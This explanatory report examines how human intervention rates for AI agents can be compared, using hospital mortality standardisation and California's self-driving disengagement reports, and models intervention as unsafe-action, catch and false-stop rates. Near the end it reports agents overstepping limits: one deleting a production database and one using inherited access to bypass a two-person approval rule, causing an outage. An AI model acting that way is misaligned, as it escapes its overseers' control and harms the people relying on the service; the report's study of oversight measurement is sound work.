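# Comparing how often humans intervene across different AI agent deployments

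## What an intervention rate is and why it is hard to compare

An intervention rate measures how often people step in while an AI agent is working. An AI agent is a system in which a large AI model takes actions as well as writing text. It reads a file or web page, picks a next step, runs a tool such as a browser or command line, looks at the result and continues. The term is loosely defined. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of criteria and metrics, that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes doing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a model directing its own process and tool use.

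The same agent can need a lot of help in one office and almost none in another, so an intervention rate describes a whole deployment, which includes the agent, its product, its permissions, its tasks and the people who supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, similarly concludes that how independently an agent works depends on the model, the user and the product together, and that tests before release cannot fully capture it.

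An intervention is a human act that stops, changes, reverses or takes over what an agent does or proposes to do. Some interventions come before the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by default waits for the user's approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. A programmer who refuses a command because it would delete a folder has intervened. Other interventions happen while the agent is working, as when a shopper who asked for shoes under $100 stops the agent after it puts a $180 pair in the basket. Others come afterwards, as when an office manager restores a meeting that an agent deleted while tidying the shared calendar overnight. The OECD calls approval beforehand "human-in-the-loop" and monitoring with the power to stop "human-on-the-loop", in a scheme that Lassiter and Bent reproduce.

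### The published formulas

To get a rate, someone has to divide the interventions by something. The top of the fraction, the numerator, is the count of interventions. The bottom is the exposure, the count of opportunities for one: tasks, sessions, hours, approval prompts or single actions. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey published in January, gives two versions:

$$\text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \qquad\qquad \text{InterventionsPerStep} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

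Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $T_i$ is the number of steps the agent takes in task $i$. Xu does not define the other two symbols. The natural reading is that $h_i$ equals 1 if anyone intervened in task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and that $H_i$ is the number of interventions in that task. The left formula then gives the share of tasks with any intervention, and the right formula gives total interventions divided by total steps.

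The percentage of tasks with an intervention and the number of interventions per step can rank two agents differently. Say one agent does four tasks, in 10, 20, 5 and 65 steps, and its supervisor steps in three times during the 20-step task and once during the 65-step task. Two of the four tasks had an intervention, which is 50%, and there were 4 interventions in 100 steps, which is 4%. Another agent does four tasks of five steps each and its supervisor steps in once, which is 25% of tasks and 5% of steps. The first agent seems to need twice as much help as the second when measured by task, but slightly less when measured by step.

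The numerator is also ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as an intervention. Xu describes the rate as how often a supervisor must step in, and gives manual approval as an example, along with correction and rollback. If approvals count, a deployment that requires approval for every action has an intervention at every step, however well the agent behaves, but if only refusals count, the same deployment's rate might be near zero.

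Xu lists both formulas under "Safety and compliance", next to the rate at which agents violate policy. Lassiter and Bent (September 2026) reprint them in a table of safety metrics, alongside measures of harm severity and risk. Neither work offers evidence that the intervention rate rises and falls with harm. The classification seems to rest on the reasonable assumption that supervisors step in when something is going wrong.

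Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) define the "human intervention rate" differently in *HAS-BENCH*, a set of test tasks for people and agents working together. Their rate is the share of all steps in a task that a human takes, including answers to the agent's questions. They call it "a descriptive cost/intensity metric" and measure safety separately. One of their safety measures checks the log for protected actions, such as changing a customer's booking, that the agent carried out without prior approval. In another, a language model judges whether each of the agent's actions was safe.

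Their results give some support to treating these separately. On 35 tasks in which certain actions needed a human's authorisation, they compared agents working alone with agents working as equal partners with a human, whose part was played by a language model. With the partner present, the share of tasks free of unauthorised actions rose by an average of 26.9 percentage points across five models. Part of this gain comes from the design, because an agent working alone has nobody to ask. Even so, the less safe arrangement here was the one with an intervention rate of zero, the lowest possible, because the agent worked alone.

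### Who wants the comparison

A company choosing between two customer-service agents wants to know which one will need human help less often, and how many staff it must keep available to provide that help. If one supplier quotes two interventions per hundred conversations and another quotes six, those figures alone may not show which agent needs less help.

An insurer has a harder version of the same problem, because it must price a policy against damage an agent may do, with few past claims to go on for a new kind of product. Serious accidents may also be too rare to count. Interventions are common enough to give a rate within weeks, so an insurer might use that rate to set the premium, or make a low rate a condition of cover.

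Regulators could use the intervention rate to choose which deployments to inspect, or to decide when a firm may remove a human check. California collected a similar figure when it required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often control went back to a human. Anthropic advises policymakers against rules that force people to approve every action, and suggests they ask whether humans are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively. A regulator who took that advice would need a way to assess this, and the intervention rate is the figure most likely to be available.

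Developers already track intervention rates. Anthropic reported that, among its own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports intervention and success rates for tasks of different lengths. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had at least one intervention. Developers can use figures like these to judge whether a new version needs less steering or whether to loosen a permission.

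Anthropic and OpenAI each measure interventions only among their own staff, and neither presents its number as a safety score. The two numbers can't be compared directly because Anthropic's is the average number of interventions per session, while OpenAI's is the share of tasks with any intervention, counting only successful tasks of a certain length. Even a change in Anthropic's own number over time could reflect a better model, more practised users, or a change in what staff asked for.

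### What hospitals have to do with it

Health services have compared hospitals by death rate for decades and have run into the same problems. The death rate depends on who the patients are and which deaths are counted. Rates of less obvious complications also depend on how hard staff look for them.

Patients come first. A hospital that takes the sickest people in the region will see more of them die, even if its care is excellent. The make-up of a hospital's patients, as far as it affects the outcome, is its case mix. The usual way of allowing for it is to ask how many deaths one would expect if patients like these died at the rates typical of some reference group, such as all hospitals in the country, and then to divide the deaths that actually happened by that number. The result is the standardised mortality ratio, or SMR:

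$$\text{SMR} = \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}}$$

Suppose that nationally 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die in hospital. Hospital A treats 600 low-risk and 400 high-risk patients, so at national rates we would expect 6 + 40 = 46 deaths. 40 patients die, so the SMR is 40/46, or 0.87, which is somewhat better than expected. Hospital B treats 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, so we would expect 9 + 10 = 19 deaths. 25 patients die, so the SMR is 25/19, or 1.32. The raw death rates are 4.0% at A and 2.5% at B, which makes B look safer even though A does better given the risk of its patients.

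For an agent, the case mix is the set of tasks it does, and it can matter at least as much. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on six kinds of work with a simulated human partner. The human's share of the steps ranged from 19.9% in research tasks to 51.5% in bargaining, with retail customer service at 25.7% and coding at 32.2%. The model and the kind of partnership were the same throughout. A firm that used this agent for research would report well under half the rate of a firm that used it for bargaining, and the difference would not show which firm ran it more safely. Standardisation means recalculating rates so that case mix no longer drives the comparison. An SMR would do this for agents, but whether one is feasible depends on finding sensible reference rates and risk groups.

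An intervention rate also depends on what is counted. A hospital that moves dying patients to a hospice lowers its count of deaths within its walls, but not its count of deaths anywhere within thirty days of admission. With agents there is far more room for choice, because "intervention" covers so many acts. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who had worked with agents to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. They described a difficulty and how it was dealt with for 588 tasks, and in 76.0% of these a human's help got the work going again. Most of that help consisted of supplying context, clarifying the requirements, diagnosing the issue or changing the method. A human took the work over in only 0.7% of cases. These are recollections, and they cover only tasks where something went wrong, but counting any help gives a figure about a hundred times as high as counting takeovers.

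Other papers measure intervention differently. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from one task to the next, counts the user's manual corrections, rollbacks and interruptions, and treats the total as a sign of how far the agent's behavior departs from what the user wanted. In robotics, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the rate as the share of time steps in which an intervention is active, and counts a robot's own request for help as an intervention. A robot that asks for help whenever it is unsure will therefore have a high rate. According to the survey, this kind of evidence is very sensitive to where engineers set the threshold for asking.

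Many interventions also have little to do with danger. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had had enough help to go on alone. An interruption may mean that the agent was about to wreck a database or that the user got bored, so interruptions are less comparable with one another than deaths are.

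Intervention rates also depend on how closely people supervise the agent. Similarly, a hospital that scans more of its surgical patients for blood clots will find more clots, and may report a worse complication rate than a hospital that scans hardly anyone. Supervisors of agents differ at least as much. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty people used the same web-browsing agent, each for ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing. Some participants rarely stepped in, while others did so often and took many of the steps themselves. A third group intervened briefly and then gave control back, and a fourth waited until late in the task and finished it themselves. The number of groups was chosen in advance, so it is not itself a finding, and some of the variation may come from the tasks participants chose.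 Still, with the same agent and largely similar tasks, the intervention rate depended heavily on who was supervising.

Intervention rates also vary with users' experience. In Anthropic's data, users with around ten Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The experienced users also let the agent run without manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20% among newer users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something needs redirecting, though experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. A firm with experienced staff could therefore have nearly twice the interruption rate of a firm of beginners using the same agent, without supervising it any less well.

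The hospital comparison is imperfect here because a patient's death is a bad outcome whether or not anyone notices it, while an intervention happens only when a supervisor notices a problem or thinks they have. An intervention is therefore a sign both that the agent may have gone wrong and that the supervision worked, and we can't separate the two from the count alone.

A lower intervention rate does not always mean that a deployment is safer. Suppose that in each of two deployments the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which should be stopped, and that supervisors never stop a harmless action. Alert supervisors in the first deployment stop 18 of the unsafe actions, for an intervention rate of 1.8%, and let 2 through. Tired supervisors in the second stop 5, for a rate of 0.5%, and let 15 through. A third deployment has a better agent that proposes only 5 unsafe actions in 1,000, and its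 supervisors stop all of them. Its rate is also 0.5%, so a buyer who saw only the rates could not distinguish it from the second deployment, even though it is the safest of the three and the second is the least safe.

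## California's twelve-year trial with self-driving cars

For nearly twelve years, California collected figures from companies testing self-driving cars on how many miles the cars had driven themselves and how often control had gone back to a human, which the state called a disengagement. Anyone could divide one number by the other, and people used the figures to compare companies, as a buyer might want to compare AI agents. But the cars, roads and test drivers differed from company to company, much as agents, tasks and supervisors differ between deployments.

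### What companies had to report

California's legislature passed a law in 2012 that allowed self-driving cars to be tested on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, wrote the detailed rules. They took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.00*. The original text, reproduced in full in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014), defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation of the car requires the test driver to switch the system off and "take immediate manual control". Under this definition, a driver did not have to report taking the wheel to park at the end of a shift.

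Companies had to report the circumstances of their disengagements, including the type of road, the weather and any roadworks, and the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. At first they also had to report how long the driver took to take control after an alert. The last version of the rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, drops the reaction times and requires companies to state whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each disengagement. It keeps the original definition of disengagement and adds a clause for cars with no driver.

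Seven companies filed the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) used them to calculate rates ranging from about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles at Google, whose car project later became Waymo, to 980 at Mercedes-Benz. Tesla reported no disengagements and gave no other data. By 2019, about 60 permit holders were driving a combined 2.88 million miles a year, according to VentureBeat. The final batch of reports covered more than 9 million test miles, according to the DMV's February 2026 announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*.

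The reports left out simulation, private test tracks and everything that happened in other states. They also left out commercial service, which needs a different permit, so they missed more driving as the industry grew. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Waymo did not have to report disengagements on the miles it drove under its commercial permit.

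### How the figures became rankings

The press ranked the companies, although the DMV did not. In February 2019, MacRumors reported Apple's first figures under the headline *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank*. Two years later, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) called the two companies with the most miles between disengagements "the leaders in the clubhouse".

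Companies publicised their disengagement rates when the numbers were good. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved to 0.09 per 1,000 miles and wrote that this "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, publicised its own improvement that year, as Techwire reported. By the following winter, both companies were disputing the metric's value. Waymo said that it "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do, and Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Claims Journal (2020) quotes both, along with a DMV spokesman who said that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another".

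The 2019 figures show how weak the basis for such a ranking could be. Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Cruise reported 0.082, according to Automotive World. Cruise had 68 disengagements in 831,040 miles. At Waymo's rate, it would have had about five fewer. Cruise also did all its California testing in San Francisco, with its hills, cable cars and dense traffic, while Waymo tested both there and in quieter suburban settings such as Mountain View. If San Francisco is harder to drive in, Cruise may have had the better system, but the two rates aren't enough to determine that.

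Both companies ranked behind Baidu, the Chinese technology firm, whose four cars had six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or 0.055 per 1,000 miles. Baidu's rate the year before was 4.86, nearly ninety times as high. The cars may have improved that much in one year, but a change in where they drove or in what Baidu counted could also explain the drop.

Cruise's disengagement rate also changed sharply within 2019. It fell by more than 60%, from 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of the year to 25 in 502,755 miles in the second. VentureBeat reported that Cruise attributed the drop to a combination of upgrades and revamped testing procedures. Upgrades improve the car, but the new procedures may only have changed the instructions given to the people supervising it, and the published rate does not separate the two effects.

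### Apple's change of counting

Apple changed what it counted between two annual reports, and its disengagement rate seemed to improve a hundredfold. It reported 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles for the twelve months to November 2018, and 64 in 7,544 miles, or 8.5 per 1,000, for the next twelve months.

Apple explained the change in a letter, detailed by AppleInsider, that the DMV released the day after the "worst rank" headline. Until June 2018, Apple reported every time a driver took over or the software handed back control. Its drivers were told to take the wheel at any sign of an emergency vehicle, a construction zone or an unexpected object in the road, so it reported a great many disengagements. From July 2018, Apple reported only "Important Disengagements", those that might otherwise have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

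| Period | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | What Apple counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 3,112 | All takeovers and software hand-backs |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 0.5 | "Important" ones only |
| December 2018 to November 2019 | 7,544 | 64 | 8.5 | Probably "important" ones only |
| December 2019 to November 2020 | 18,805 | 130 | 6.9 | Probably "important" ones only |

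Apple's reported rate fell by a factor of about 6,000 when the definition changed. The 871.65 figure blends the two methods, because the reporting year included seven months of the old counting and five of the new. It implies roughly 69,500 disengagements, all but 28 of them in the first seven months, when Apple drove less than a third of the year's miles.

Apple said in its letter that it expected future reports to focus on important disengagements. If it did so in 2019, the fair comparison is between 0.5 important disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018 and 8.5 in 2019. That is about a seventeenfold rise, although the reported rate fell about a hundredfold. The cars did not necessarily get worse, since Apple drove far fewer miles in 2019 and may have used them for harder tests. Fortune (2021) listed the 2018, 2019 and 2020 figures together without mentioning the new reporting threshold,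 and took the latest figure to suggest that the technology had improved.

MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) noted the change and pointed out that Apple would rank much better if other companies used similar thresholds. It is hard to tell how similar their thresholds were, but Google's early practice was closer to Apple's later one. Google reported driver takeovers only when safe operation had required them, and it replayed them in a simulator to see what would have happened without the driver. Dixit and colleagues report that 13 of the 69 takeovers Google disclosed would have ended in a collision, and that Google judged the other 56 to be safety-critical too. Although both companies reported under the same legal definition, Google's reports therefore contained a selected set of serious events, while Apple's first report contained tens of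 thousands of mostly precautionary ones.

Before it filed any figures, Apple had warned the DMV in an April 2017 letter that companies reported disengagements inconsistently and that the resulting press coverage had confused the public (Apple, 2017). It asked the DMV to count only unexpected events in which the driver had to take control to prevent a crash or a traffic violation. This would exclude takeovers at the driver's discretion and software errors that did not affect safety. The DMV did not change its definition, and fifteen months later Apple adopted one very similar to what it had proposed.

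### Disengagements and crashes

California also required a report of any crash involving a test car, so we can examine whether disengagements had much to do with harm. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) compared the two sets of records for the year to November 2017. In both September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements.

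Over the whole year, Cruise had 105 disengagements and 21 crashes in 131,676 miles, and Waymo had 63 disengagements and 4 crashes in 352,545 miles. Cruise's disengagement rate was therefore between four and five times Waymo's, while its crash rate was fourteen times Waymo's. Disengagements ranked the companies in the same order as crashes but understated the difference in crash rates by a factor of about three. Cruise's disengagement trend over the year was even more misleading. It improved from one disengagement every 395 miles in the first three months to one every 5,224 in the last three, and September and October fell in or just before those last three months.

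*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) linked crash reports to disengagement reports and found that only about 35% of crashes in autonomous mode involved a disengagement. A crash without a disengagement usually doesn't mean that the test driver failed to supervise the car. Of the twelve accidents that Dixit and colleagues list up to February 2016, the self-driving car was at fault in one. In most of the others, another vehicle ran into it from behind or scraped its side, often while it was standing still, and a test driver could have done little.

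The self-driving car may still have contributed to crashes that were legally someone else's fault. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the other drivers often expected it to behave differently. Federal regulators later investigated Cruise over complaints that its cars braked too hard and got hit from behind, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. A car that brakes unnecessarily can cause a collision before its test driver has any reason to take over, so a count of takeovers will tend to miss this problem.

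Most disengagements did not lead to a crash. Boggs and colleagues examined 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes from the California programme, according to a later review in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*. That is well over a thousand disengagements for every crash. A takeover may have prevented a crash, so the low number of crashes doesn't show that the takeovers were unnecessary. But almost all the events in the total involved no visible harm, so any link between the total and harm depends on which of those events a company chose to include.

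Occasionally the disengagement itself was dangerous. In October 2021, a rounding error caused the driving system to shut itself down in a test car belonging to Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer. The car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown, according to the Assembly's paper. In a disengagement rate, this event counts the same as a driver taking over early at a construction zone.

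In the strongest statistical result in this literature, Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the miles a company drove in a month and the accidents it had, and 0.98 when they used running totals. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because running totals can only go up, so two of them will nearly always correlate. The result supports using miles as the measure of exposure. It doesn't show whether companies with lower disengagement rates also have fewer crashes per mile, and Bigelow's comparison of two companies in a single year is too small to answer that.

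The crash records also revealed gaps in the disengagement records. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched the two sets of records for 2015 to 2019 and found that some disengagements just before a crash appeared in the collision reports but not in the disengagement reports. The study also created its own categories of cause, because the DMV never required companies to use the same terms.

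### The case against the reports, and for them

Critics had three main complaints, the first of which was that companies tested on different kinds of roads. Chris Urmson, the head of the self-driving company Aurora and former head of Google's car project, asked whether 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads were comparable to 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, called comparison between companies "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. Smith said a company could make itself look good by driving a lot of easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. Bosch did roughly the reverse, telling Bigelow that its three cars in California were there specifically to try out unusual and difficult situations. It reported 598 disengagements in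 1,454 miles in 2017.

Standardising the rates by type of road, as hospitals do by type of patient, would have dealt with some of this, but it was impossible with California's data. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but only a total for the miles, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives this as one reason the rates could not support a safety requirement. An AI developer that records the type of task for each intervention, but only the total number of sessions, will likewise be unable to calculate a rate for each type of task.

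Companies also had discretion over what to count. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues on the blog Safe Autonomy that some filtering is reasonable, since nothing can be learned from switching the system off at the end of the day. As an example of filtering too much, he imagines a company that reports a takeover only if a later simulation shows that the car would have hit something. It seems fair to leave out a takeover when the car would have missed a pedestrian by ten feet, but this rule would also leave out a miss of one inch, which ought to count.

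Koopman was more worried about the test drivers. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble gets a worse rate than one that tells them to wait longer. In another of Koopman's examples, a driver who knows that management is watching the numbers lets the car run a red light late at night with nobody around. Urmson described a milder version, in which the pressure makes drivers hesitate to switch the system on at all. Neither offers evidence that this happened, and Koopman says the examples are hypothetical. Still, the incentive exists because each reported takeover worsens the rate, and it would also apply to an office worker whose employer wants fewer refusals of an agent's requests. Koopman concluded that governments should stop requiring the reports and instead collect measures of how safely companies conduct their road tests.

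Some evidence suggests that a driver's readiness to take over depends on more than the immediate situation. In Google's and Mercedes-Benz's early data, months with more automatic hand-backs per mile also had more takeovers by choice, with a correlation of 0.73. Dixit and colleagues suggest that drivers who have seen the system fail trust it less and step in sooner. This explanation is plausible but not established, because difficult roads could cause more of both, and the large difference between the two companies could also produce the correlation.

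People who defended the reports mostly argued that there was no alternative. Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, told Bigelow that the public had no idea what was happening in other states, because those states did not ask companies for the information. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, accepted some of the companies' objections but found others "disingenuous", because the companies could have explained the circumstances of each disengagement more fully and did not. Even Koopman found it hard to blame people for using the numbers when the developers were so secretive.

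Even if the reports could not rank companies, they might still show one company's progress over time. Waymo provides the strongest example. Its disengagements per 1,000 miles fell from 0.8 in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016, 0.18 in 2017, 0.09 in 2018, 0.076 in 2019 and about 0.03 in 2020. A fall this large, through large changes in mileage, is hard to attribute to chance, and it would be surprising if none of it came from better cars. But a trend is reliable only if the measurements are consistent, and Apple's figures show how inconsistent one company's series can be. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that a company may alter the threshold at which its car hands back control, and will probably change the technology from year to year. Improvement can also raise the rate. Koopman points out that a company whose cars have become good enough to start driving in the rain will probably see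 more disengagements that week.

When the DMV released the final batch of reports in February 2026, it repeated that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog used the reports to point out that Nuro, a partner in Uber's planned robotaxi service, had fallen from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 in a year. The DMV's warning doesn't cover comparisons of one company's results across years, but the decline is hard to interpret without knowing where Nuro drove in each year.

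### What replaced the reports

The California DMV ended disengagement reporting when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department writes that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Waymo had said something similar six years earlier.

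The department writes that its old rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". But the rule's text, which the Assembly's paper quotes correctly, covers only detected failures and takeovers that safe operation required. In the department's favour, the 2014 version included an item on whether a disengagement was part of a planned test, which suggests that the DMV expected to receive reports of some deliberate ones. However, the last version no longer had that item, and the definition had always been narrow.

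The department's description is closer to what some companies reported, such as Apple before July 2018, than to the rule itself. The rule did not cover every deactivation, so narrowing it further is not the obvious fix. Companies interpreted this already narrow rule in ways that differed by a factor of thousands, because each decided for itself when safety had "required" a takeover.

Four kinds of report now take the place of the old one, alongside crash reports that follow the federal format:

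- System failures. During tests with a driver, companies report each takeover that responds to a malfunction or degradation which stops the system from driving reliably. They give the time, the coordinates and the cause.
- Immobilisations. These are cases where a car with no driver stops in a traffic lane, cannot go on, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. Until now the DMV had heard of them only through social media and the news, according to the Assembly's paper.
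- Hard braking. A test car's braking counts if it sheds at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
- Miles travelled, which companies now report monthly, for commercial service as well as testing.

The system-failure report still counts human interventions, but under narrower conditions. The industry asked for it. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, published during the consultation, records that commenters wanted it to replace disengagement reports, to avoid burdensome reporting of routine events with no bearing on safety. Apple's 76,557 entries support that argument, though the companies also had an interest in a smaller number.

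The narrower trigger may also leave out some safety takeovers. A test driver might take over because the car is edging towards a cyclist, even though every sensor and program is working as designed. Under the old text this was a disengagement, since safe operation required it. Under the new text it counts only if the company, which still makes that decision, regards the car's misjudgement as a malfunction. Companies have less discretion over the immobilisation count, because a car stuck in a traffic lane is visible to everyone behind it, although a stop that a remote adviser resolves without driving the car appears to fall outside the definition. Only the braking threshold needs no human judgement, since the car's instruments can record the speed, deceleration and time.

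## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

Readers took California's disengagement rate as a measure of how good each company's cars were, how safely it tested them and how soon it could stop using test drivers. One number could not measure all three, and an intervention rate for AI agents is limited in the same way. Simple algebra shows what determines the rate and which questions it can help answer.

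### What goes into the rate

Take an agent that proposes $N$ actions, and suppose that a supervisor either stops each action or lets it through. Some of the actions are unsafe, in the sense that the supervisor ought to stop them. Their share is the unsafe-action rate, $u$, so there are $uN$ unsafe actions and $(1-u)N$ acceptable ones. Supervisors stop a share $c$ of the unsafe actions, which is the catch rate, and a share $f$ of the acceptable ones, which is the false-stop rate. That makes $ucN$ justified stops and $(1-u)fN$ mistaken ones. Adding these and dividing by $N$ gives the intervention rate:

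$$r = uc + (1-u)f$$

The remaining $uN - ucN$ unsafe actions go ahead. As a share of all actions, they are the escaped-action rate:

$$\text{escaped-action rate} = u(1-c)$$

This holds by definition, however the supervisors behave, as long as stops are the only kind of intervention. Other kinds of help, such as answering the agent's questions, would need separate terms.

A deployment's logs usually show $r$ but none of the three quantities behind it. A reviewer could split $r$ into its two parts by sorting the stops into justified and mistaken ones. But the escaped actions are among those that nobody stopped, so reviewing the stops won't reveal them.

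The earlier example of alert and tired supervisors assumed that nobody stops a harmless action. But if nervous supervisors stop 2% of harmless actions, even an agent that never does anything unsafe will have an intervention rate of 2%.

A fuller example includes all three quantities. In deployment A, 2% of the agent's actions are unsafe and the supervisors catch 80% of them. In deployment B, 4% are unsafe and the supervisors catch 10% of them. In both deployments, the supervisors stop 1% of acceptable actions.

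| Per 10,000 actions | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions proposed | 200 | 400 |
| Unsafe actions stopped | 160 | 40 |
| Unsafe actions that escape | 40 | 360 |
| Acceptable actions stopped | 98 | 96 |
| All interventions | 258 | 136 |

B's intervention rate is about half of A's (1.36% versus 2.58%), but its escaped-action rate is nine times as high (3.6% versus 0.4%). B's agent and supervisors are both worse than A's, and the worse supervision lowers the intervention rate by more than the worse agent raises it.

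False stops make up 38% of the interventions at A and 71% at B, because acceptable actions are much more common than unsafe ones. If A's supervisors began to catch every unsafe action, their intervention rate would rise from 2.58% to 2.98%. If they instead began to stop 2% of acceptable actions, it would rise to 3.56%. When unsafe actions are rare, a change in the intervention rate may have more to do with how often supervisors stop acceptable actions than with unsafe actions.

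### Three questions, and who is asking

Someone comparing two intervention rates may want to know which agent proposes fewer unsafe actions, which deployment lets fewer of them through, or which deployment requires more human work. In the example, A is better on both safety questions, but B has the lower intervention rate.

A company choosing an agent for its own staff to supervise should care mostly about $u$, because it will supply the supervisors itself. A developer comparing two versions of a model is in the same position. For them the intervention rate can be useful if the same people supervise both agents on the same tasks. With equal $c$ and $f$, the difference between two agents' rates is:

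$$r_B - r_A = (u_B - u_A)(c - f)$$

Under the same supervisors, the worse agent has the higher intervention rate as long as those supervisors are more likely to stop an unsafe action than an acceptable one. If A's supervisors took over B's agent, its rate would be 4.16%, clearly above the 2.58% for A's agent. With B's supervisors, the rates would be 1.36% for B's agent and 1.18% for A's. B's agent would still have the higher rate, but the gap is so small that chance could easily reverse the order in a short trial. Inattentive supervisors make agents look alike. Even attentive ones may not catch the same share of both agents' mistakes, since one agent may make blatant errors and the other subtle ones.

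A regulator deciding whether a firm may drop its human check also needs $u$, because without the check every unsafe action goes through. Escaped actions would rise from 0.4% to 2% at A, and from 3.6% to 4% at B. The rise is smaller at B because its check stops only a tenth of unsafe actions, so it is not a good reason to let B drop its check first.

An insurer needs the escaped-action rate, since supervisors have already dealt with the actions they stopped, and it would also want to know how much each escaped action is likely to cost. Regulators choosing which deployments to inspect and customers whose data the agent handles need the escaped-action rate too. None of them can calculate it from $r$ alone, because they also need an estimate of the catch rate, which someone has to obtain separately, for example by planting known unsafe actions among real ones.

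They also need that estimate for the particular deployment. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and the founder found out afterwards. In another, an agent that had inherited an engineer's access rights bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service offline for about thirteen hours. Even an alert supervisor can't stop an action that is over before they see it. The collection includes only failures, so it can't show how often supervision works, but it gives reason to doubt a catch rate that a supplier measured at one customer and quotes to another.

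The rate $r$ itself is most useful for planning staffing. Deployment A will interrupt people's work about twice as often as B, and for staffing it doesn't matter whether the interruptions were justified. But $r$ covers only part of the work. If supervisors must approve every action, they read 10,000 requests in either deployment, and the 258 or 136 refusals are a small part of that work.

The amount of human work can also depend on a setting, as with robots that ask for help whenever they are unsure. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard system for agents that search the web and write reports. The guard classifies material as safe or harmful, and asks the user to confirm whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 in the standard mode, 0.7 in the cautious mode and 0.8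 in the conservative mode, so a stricter mode can question the user more often. The paper reports separately how often the guard flags harmless material and how often it misses harmful material. These rates correspond to $f$ and $1-c$, and a buyer would learn more from them than from a count of the guard's interventions.

### When a higher rate is better

If B's supervisors became as alert as A's, B's intervention rate would triple, from 1.36% to 4.16%, and its escaped actions would fall from 3.6% to 0.8%. Anyone aiming for a low intervention rate would conclude that B had become much worse.

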